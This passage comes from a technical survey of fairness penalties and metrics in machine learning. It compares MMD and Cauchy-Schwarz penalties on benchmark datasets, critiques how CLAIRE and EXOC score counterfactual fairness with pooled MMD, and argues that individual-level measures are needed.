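where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, V is the variance of the estimate, and c sets the test's threshold. Earlier researchers who wanted to maximise power could leave out c. Someone who wants to minimise power cannot, because without c the formula never gives less than 50 percent, even if the groups are identical. Deka and Sutherland tried estimating c with a permutation test on each batch, but c then depended so strongly on the MMD estimate that training rarely got the power below about 50 percent. Using separate data for the two estimates helped but halved the effective batch size.

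A test based on the block estimate has a simpler formula. The average over b blocks is approximately normal, so the threshold is a known constant. For a 5 percent false alarm rate, power is approximately

Φ(√b × MMD²/√V_B − 1.64)

where V_B is the variance of the estimate in one block. If the groups are identical, this equals 5 percent, as it should. MMD-B-Fair uses the formula for a hypothetical block test and estimates MMD² and V_B from the whole batch. It does this for several bandwidths at once, so that the network cannot hide group differences at a scale that a single kernel would miss.

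Deka and Sutherland trained with batches of 64, so an MMD objective can work with batches of that size. On three datasets, classifiers predicted the sensitive attribute from the representation no better than always guessing the larger group. But a two-sample test is more sensitive than a classifier to small differences, and later predictors could still use the differences that remained. Deka and Sutherland learned a representation of patients' insurance records for one task and then trained ordinary classifiers on it for five others. The version designed for parity left parity gaps of 13 to 34 percentage points between age groups. A version designed for equalized odds left smaller gaps, of 4 to 18 points. A trained representation can therefore be far from the exact independence that the guarantee requires.

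### The Cauchy-Schwarz comparison

Liu and colleagues propose using the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence as the penalty instead of MMD. Its formula is

log(average within group 0) + log(average within group 1) − 2 log(average between groups)

The experiments compared six training methods on five datasets. The prediction target was income in Adult and ACS-I, reoffending in COMPAS, travel time in ACS-T, and the "attractive" label in CelebA. The baselines were a network with no penalty and four networks that each penalized one measure: the gap in average predictions, MMD, HSIC, or mutual information. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the parity gap in percentage points, both averaged over ten splits of the data.

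| Dataset and attribute | No penalty | Mean gap | MMD | Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.6 / 16.5 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 81.9 / 2.5 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 / 13.5 | 83.6 / 2.5 | 83.1 / 2.6 | 83.5 / 2.2 |
| COMPAS, gender | 66.9 / 13.2 | 64.2 / 5.8 | 64.8 / 3.1 | 64.3 / 1.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 / 17.2 | 65.0 / 8.7 | 64.4 / 4.4 | 65.6 / 1.8 |
| ACS-I, gender | 82.0 / 10.3 | 81.3 / 1.0 | 80.9 / 2.5 | 81.9 / 0.8 |
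| ACS-I, race | 81.2 / 10.1 | 81.3 / 0.6 | 80.2 / 1.5 | 80.8 / 0.8 |
| ACS-T, gender | 66.2 / 8.3 | 65.4 / 0.3 | 64.5 / 1.2 | 65.7 / 0.2 |
| ACS-T, race | 66.4 / 9.3 | 65.0 / 0.8 | 65.7 / 4.0 | 65.2 / 0.6 |
| CelebA, gender | 78.1 / 51.7 | 62.4 / 0.5 | 62.5 / 1.4 | 65.1 / 1.0 |
| CelebA, age | 78.1 / 41.7 | 66.8 / 2.4 | 65.8 / 3.5 | 65.3 / 1.3 |

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left a smaller parity gap than MMD in all ten cases and had higher accuracy in seven. Some of the differences are negligible. For gender on Adult, the gap is 2.42 points with Cauchy-Schwarz and 2.47 with MMD, with standard deviations between splits of 0.85 and 0.52. The mutual-information penalty left the smallest gap in all four comparisons on Adult and ACS-I, but with lower accuracy than Cauchy-Schwarz. On CelebA, every penalty lowered accuracy substantially. Always guessing the more common label would be right about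 51 percent of the time, so a fall from 78 to 65 percent removes about half of the network's advantage over guessing.

The largest difference was in equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in each group. For gender on Adult, the MMD penalty increased the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 to about 17.5 points, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced it to 2.3.

Liu and colleagues apply the MMD penalty to the internal representation and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty to the predictions, so either the distance or its placement could explain the results. A better comparison would apply both penalties to the same output.

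Liu and colleagues object to MMD's sensitivity to variance and scale, and they also argue that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence gives a tighter bound on unfairness. Their proof compares it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never smaller than the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence for normal distributions. The same ordering does not hold for MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, if the two groups have the same average within-group similarity, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is at least as large as MMD². For the four scores above, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 2.57 and MMD² is 1.16.

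A better argument for using the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence in training is that an MMD penalty with a narrow kernel gives almost no guidance when the groups are far apart. Suppose everyone in each group has the same score and the two groups' scores are four bandwidths apart. Moving the scores a tenth of a bandwidth closer reduces the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence from 16 to 15.2 but reduces MMD² by only 0.0003.

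### Networks that infer the group

A network can reach parity by inferring each person's group and adjusting their score accordingly. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) found that this happens in practice, though its penalty was the squared gap between the groups' average scores rather than MMD with a characteristic kernel.

They chose nine attributes from CelebA and formed all 72 pairs of one attribute to predict and another to protect. For each pair, they trained networks with 12 values of λ, froze them, and trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from the last internal layer. The classifier's accuracy tended to rise with λ in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the network predicted "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage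 points, to 98 percent.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that uses inferred gender openly. It has one output f(x) for the original task and another, g(x), that is close to 0 or 1 depending on the person's apparent gender. The network makes a positive decision when

f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂ > 0

This amounts to a different threshold on f for each gender. With suitable a₁ and a₂, these thresholds reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as retraining the network from a new random start. When Lohaus and colleagues replaced each person's g(x) with the median for the other gender, up to 30 percent of decisions changed, compared with about 7 percent from retraining alone.

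The result is also plausible for an MMD penalty on scores, because such a penalty constrains only the output and leaves the network free to use group membership internally. A penalty on the last internal layer directly discourages this use. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their findings to hold for methods that learn fair representations, though they leave open whether earlier layers would still separate the groups. Their main experiments also used photographs, in which gender is usually easy to infer. A file with few proxies would give a network less information about group membership. *FAIRER* (2023), a later paper on a related problem, argues that existing penalties do not make a network reach its decisions in the same way for different groups, and proposes training it to do so.

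Lohaus and colleagues argue that many such networks are probably unlawful in the United States. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, even to remedy a disparity. The two-output network does this by design. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a penalised network that behaves the same way should also count as disparate treatment. The evidence for this is stronger for the system as a whole than for any one person, because retrained networks disagree about individuals. They conclude that the law should change to explicitly allow these techniques.

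The 30 percent figure comes from a flip test, which changes g(x) and leaves f(x) alone, so it does not measure violations of counterfactual fairness. A penalised network could fail the flip test and still be counterfactually fair, like X + 10A in the admission test model, depending on how group membership affected the features.

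## What MMD shows about counterfactual fairness

Several papers report MMD as a score for counterfactual fairness, with lower values for fairer predictors. The score is the MMD between the distribution of predictions when everyone's group is set to one value and the distribution when it is set to another. Because each distribution pools the whole population, the score can be zero even if almost every individual's prediction depends on their group.

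### How CLAIRE and EXOC compute the score

CLAIRE is the method that Ma, Guo and colleagues proposed for learning without a given causal graph. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, proposed a rival called EXOC. Both papers score predictors in three steps:

1. For each person in the test data, generate the features they would have had under every value of the sensitive attribute.
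2. Run the predictor on these features and collect the predictions separately for each value. With three racial groups, this gives three sets of predictions, each covering the whole population.
3. Calculate the MMD between each pair of sets and average the results.

Ma, Guo and colleagues generate the features for the law school data by treating the Level 2 model of Kusner and colleagues as the truth, while Tian and colleagues use a neural network.

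CLAIRE first trains its own generator of counterfactual features. It then trains a predictor with a penalty that pushes the predictor's internal representation of a person to be the same for their actual and generated features. A second penalty favours representations that have the same relationship to the outcome in every group. This penalty is meant to exclude features like the car in the salary example, which is a result of the outcome, not a cause.

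EXOC starts from Kusner and colleagues' latent variable, knowledge, and adds an auxiliary variable that it assumes causes both the sensitive attribute, A, and the outcome. Like a mother's race, this variable is not a descendant of A, so the predictor may use it. A further penalty trades accuracy for fairness. On synthetic law school data, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 2 lowered the MMD score from 4.5 to 1.3 and raised the root mean squared error from 0.875 to 0.909.

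Tian and colleagues also argue that the auxiliary variable reduces how much a prediction can change. For a linear model with normal variables, they derive a limit on this change of |α(a′ − a)| + 3√2|β|σ_K without the auxiliary variable and 3√(2(α²σ_S² + β²σ_K²)) with it. Here α is the weight on the sensitive attribute in the first limit and on the auxiliary variable in the second, β is the weight on knowledge, and σ_S and σ_K are the standard deviations of the auxiliary variable and knowledge. But the second limit isn't always lower. For example, if the weights, the standard deviations and a′ − a all equal 1, the limits are 5.2 and 6. Both calculations also use a new random draw of a person's knowledge in each world, although knowledge should stay the same when only the group changes.

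### Results on the law school data

Tian and colleagues tested six predictors of first-year grades on the real data and on a synthetic version. The figures after ± show the variation over five runs.

| Predictor | MMD score, synthetic data | MMD score, real data | Root mean squared error, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.940 |
| All features, including race | 278.9 ± 25.8 | 574.0 ± 104.8 | 0.883 |
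| Unaware | 40.3 ± 3.2 | 48.7 ± 3.9 | 0.917 |
| Latent knowledge | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 0.904 |
| CLAIRE | 6.7 ± 0.5 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 0.910 |
| EXOC | 3.8 ± 0.6 | 4.7 ± 0.6 | 0.902 |

On the synthetic data, the root mean squared error was 0.862 with all features, 0.874 for EXOC, 0.894 for latent knowledge, 0.897 for CLAIRE and 0.938 for the constant.

The gap between the first two non-constant predictors and the other three is far too large to be noise. EXOC's lead over latent knowledge is much less certain, because it is about the size of the variation between runs. EXOC's accuracy advantage on the synthetic data is clearer.

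A predictor that barely predicts the outcome can also easily get a low MMD score. On the real Adult data, the latent-variable predictor scored 4.4, compared with 78.4 for the predictor with all features. But it predicted income correctly for 72.7 percent of people, compared with 72.4 percent for a constant predictor.

The two papers' results for CLAIRE differ. In Ma, Guo and colleagues' own test on the law school data, CLAIRE's two versions scored 4.30 and 4.29, about the same as latent knowledge at 4.31. Tian and colleagues found CLAIRE clearly worse than latent knowledge. The papers' Wasserstein-1 distances for latent knowledge differ even more, at 0.019 and 3.98, although their distances for the predictor with all features are similar, at 65.7 and 82.7.

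### What kernel gives a score of 279?

Neither paper states which kernel or bandwidth it used, or whether its scores are MMD or MMD². A single Gaussian kernel cannot produce these scores, because its MMD² never exceeds 2. A sum of five Gaussian kernels has a limit of 10, still far below the score of 279.

A linear kernel doesn't fit either. It puts no upper limit on MMD², but a value of 279 would require group averages about 17 grade points apart. The actual grades have a standard deviation of about 0.94, and the errors above imply roughly 0.37 for the full model's predictions. The Wasserstein distances have the same problem, since predictions this close together can't be 69 points apart on average.

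The papers may report their results multiplied by 100, although neither mentions such a factor. Without it, the Wasserstein distance for the full model on synthetic data would be 0.69 grade points, and the MMD² would be 2.79, which is possible for a sum of several Gaussian kernels.

The lowest scores are also hard to interpret. In Ma, Guo and colleagues' results, switching from all features to latent knowledge divides the Wasserstein distance by about 3,500 but the MMD score by only 60. If they used the biased estimate, sampling error could explain this, because that estimate stays above zero even when two distributions are identical, unless the predictor is constant, in which case all similarities are 1 and the score is exactly 0. Most of the 4.3 MMD score might then be bias, and a difference between 4.30 and 4.31 would be meaningless. Comparing each score with the scores from randomly shuffled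 predictions would show how much of each score is noise.

### Why the pooled score measures demographic parity

Let Ŷ_a be the prediction a person would receive if their group were a. The pooled score compares the distribution of Ŷ_a across the whole population with that of Ŷ_a′. If A is ignorable, then for every cut-off t,

P(Ŷ_a ≤ t) = P(Ŷ_a ≤ t | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a)

The first equality holds because ignorability means that people in group a have the same distribution of potential predictions as everyone else. The second holds because Ŷ_a is the actual prediction for people in group a. The pooled MMD is therefore the MMD between the groups' actual predictions, and with a characteristic kernel it is 0 exactly when demographic parity holds. A school that assumes ignorability can calculate this MMD from predictions and group labels, so generating counterfactuals only adds error.

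Suppose four applicants would have ranks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in either group. The reversed-rank predictor gives them those same values as members of group 0, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as members of group 1. Both sets contain the same numbers, so the pooled MMD is 0, even though every applicant's prediction changes with their group. A predictor that subtracts 0.1 from everyone's rank in group 1 changes each prediction less, but its pooled MMD is positive.

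Without ignorability, the pooled score doesn't necessarily measure parity. For example, the earlier rule of admitting everyone from one region is counterfactually fair and has a pooled score of 0 under the true causal model, but its parity gap is 40 percentage points. Every counterfactually fair predictor has a true pooled score of 0, because changing a person's group doesn't change the distribution of their predictions. If the causal model is right, a score reliably above 0 is therefore evidence against counterfactual fairness, but a score of 0 is evidence for it only if something rules out cancelling effects.

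The same limit applies to Kusner and colleagues' original check, which plotted the distributions of predicted grades before and after altering race or sex. The plots could show that a predictor was unfair, but not that it was fair. In some settings, changes in individual predictions cannot cancel out, for example when people keep their rank and predictions never fall as a single feature rises.

EXOC's causal graph violates ignorability because the auxiliary variable causes both race and the outcome. But EXOC's generator is designed to make the latent variables independent of race. If it does, and also reproduces each group's features accurately, the proof applies to the generated data whether or not ignorability holds in reality, so the reported score measures parity.

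### Generators trained with an MMD penalty

CLAIRE and EXOC both generate features with a variational autoencoder, which encodes a person's features and outcome as a latent vector H and decodes them from H and the person's group. To produce a counterfactual, the decoder receives the same H with a different group. If H revealed the person's race, the decoder could ignore the group it receives, and the counterfactual would hardly differ from the original. One version of CLAIRE and EXOC's generator therefore minimise

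reconstruction loss + α × average of MMD(H in group a, H in group a′) over pairs of groups

where α sets the weight of the penalty.

Kusner and colleagues criticised a similar penalty in the autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues as "neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness". They argued that a causal mechanism has to justify the equation for the features, and that the latent variables inferred from a justified model do not need this correction.

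The penalty isn't sufficient because independence does not determine which applicants in the two groups correspond to each other. Suppose H equals an applicant's rank in group 0 and 1 minus their rank in group 1. H then has the same distribution in both groups, so the penalty is 0, and a decoder given H and the group can reconstruct every score. But the generator matches the best applicants in one group with the worst in the other, so the reversed-rank predictor would pass even an individual-level test that uses these counterfactuals. Training neural networks may tend to produce smoother solutions, but the loss does not require them.

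The penalty isn't necessary either, and it can do harm. In the example where only people who score at least 60 apply, applicants from group 1 have a higher average U. Forcing the latent variable to have the same distribution in both groups removes this real difference and makes the counterfactuals wrong.

Another problem with CLAIRE and EXOC is that their encoders do not receive the person's group. In the admission test model, the same score implies a different U in each group, so inferring U requires knowing the group. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that omitting the group means assuming that the group is independent of the latent variables given the features and the outcome, which is usually false. But including the group can make the latent variables depend on it.

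Grari and colleagues measured this dependence with the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that can be produced by transforming the two variables. On the Adult dataset, with encoders that did not take the group as an input, the maximal correlation between the latent variables and gender was 0.61 without a penalty. It was 0.61 and 0.69 with two kinds of MMD penalty, and 0.18 with an adversarial penalty, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the latent variables. Ma, Guo and colleagues also tried an adversarial version of CLAIRE, but its score was almost the same as the MMD version's. Their pooled score may be too coarse to show the difference.

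Errors in the generator also affect fairness measurements. Grari and colleagues built a synthetic insurance dataset in which they knew each customer's true counterfactual. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between each customer's actual and counterfactual predictions, in logits.

| Generator used in training | Fairness penalty | Generated counterfactuals | True counterfactuals |
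|---|---|---|---|
| No independence penalty | No | 0.109 | 0.181 |
| No independence penalty | Yes | 0.076 | 0.133 |
| MMD | No | 0.107 | 0.178 |
| MMD | Yes | 0.089 | 0.156 |
| Adversarial | No | 0.143 | 0.184 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

In every row, the generated counterfactuals understated the predictor's unfairness. The adversarial method did best by a wide margin, but its true unfairness was 14 times the measured value. Its predictor was trained on counterfactuals from the same kind of generator used to test it. Its accuracy was 93 percent, compared with over 99 percent without a fairness penalty.

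### Comparing each person with themselves

To test fairness for individuals, an auditor has to pair each person's actual and counterfactual predictions. The simplest measure is the average absolute or squared difference within pairs. An average can hide a few very large changes, so the auditor should also report the share of people whose prediction changes by more than a tolerance ε. If the counterfactual is uncertain, the auditor instead reports the share who fail the (ε, δ) condition.

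The table applies these measures to the four applicants. MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2.

| Measure | Reversed ranks | 0.1 lower in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled MMD² | 0 | 0.034 |
| Pooled Wasserstein-1 distance | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average absolute change | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of predictions that change by more than 0.3 | 50% | 0% |
| Average individual MMD² | 1.38 | 0.24 |

The pooled measures rank the reversed-rank predictor as fairer, and the individual measures rank it as much less fair.

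The last row uses MMD separately for each person. The auditor draws many values of the background variables from P(U | x, a), calculates the predictions with the person's actual group and with another group, and finds the MMD between the two sets. With a characteristic kernel, the true value is 0 for everyone exactly when the predictor meets Kusner and colleagues' definition. If the file determines U, each set contains a single repeated value, and

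MMD² = 2(1 − k(ŷ, ŷ′))

where ŷ and ŷ′ are the two predictions. For a small difference and a Gaussian kernel, this is approximately (ŷ − ŷ′)²/σ². In that case, the plain difference carries the same information in more useful units.

Individual MMD is more useful when the counterfactual is uncertain. If a school tosses a separate coin in each world, the paired difference averages 0.5 but the individual MMD is 0. Paired differences therefore test the stricter version of counterfactual fairness, which requires equal predictions, while individual MMD tests the original definition. With few draws per person, the auditor should use the unbiased estimate so that sampling error doesn't look like unfairness.

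Pooled MMD cannot exceed the average individual MMD, because the difference between the two pooled mean embeddings is the average of the individual difference vectors, and the length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths. A large pooled score therefore shows that some individuals' predictions depend on their group. A small pooled score does not rule this out, since individual effects in opposite directions can cancel.

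Generali Lince and colleagues compare groups among people with the same latent ability. This still compares distributions, but it detects reversed ranks if ability determines rank. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, but MMD could replace it. HSCIC, another kernel method, also conditions on other variables instead of pooling everyone. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues adapt HSCIC as a baseline for their own method.

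In their theory, Tian and colleagues define counterfactual fairness as a limit on how much each person's prediction changes, but they report only pooled distances in their experiments. Reporting the share of people within that limit would have matched the definition.

### Testing on real data

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues compare methods only on data with known counterfactuals. They simulated 101,570 law school applicants and predicted who would pass the bar exam, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They scored each method by

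accuracy − γ × average squared difference between actual and counterfactual predictions

for values of γ from 0.1 to 1. Their method had the highest score, by up to about 30 percent. This tests the right quantity, but only in worlds that follow the simulation's equations.

The paper does not rank the methods on real data, because nobody can observe the true counterfactuals. For the Adult dataset, it plots the predicted incomes of men and women, whose distributions are expected to be more similar under a fairer predictor. This comparison tests demographic parity, not counterfactual fairness. The paper also shows how accuracy and individual differences change with the fairness penalty, but it uses counterfactuals from its own generator, so errors in the generator could make the predictor look fairer than it is.

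The measurement's possible error depends on both the predictor and the generator. If moving the features by one unit changes a prediction by at most C, the true root mean squared difference is at most the measured one plus C times the generator's root mean squared error. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues give a related bound. On real data, the generator's error is unknown.

Even under their theory's favourable assumptions, each person has two possible counterfactuals, one that preserves the person's rank and one that reverses it. They train ten generators and penalise the predictor for the largest average difference that any of them produces. This protects against reversed ranks only if at least one generator produces them. In the version published in April 2026, they stress that without such assumptions, even infinite data cannot ensure counterfactual fairness.

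A school can report a range for the average absolute change in predictions between two groups instead of relying on one generator. If A is ignorable, the lower end is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' predictions, which is the average difference when people are matched at the same rank. The upper end is the average difference when the highest prediction in one group is matched with the lowest in the other, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. For a predictor that satisfies parity and spreads its scores evenly from 0 to 1, the range is 0 to 0.5. Assumptions about the correlation ρ between a person's scores in the two groups can narrow the range. The pooled MMD cannot reflect these assumptions, and for the standardised test score in Silva's example it is 0 whatever ρ is.
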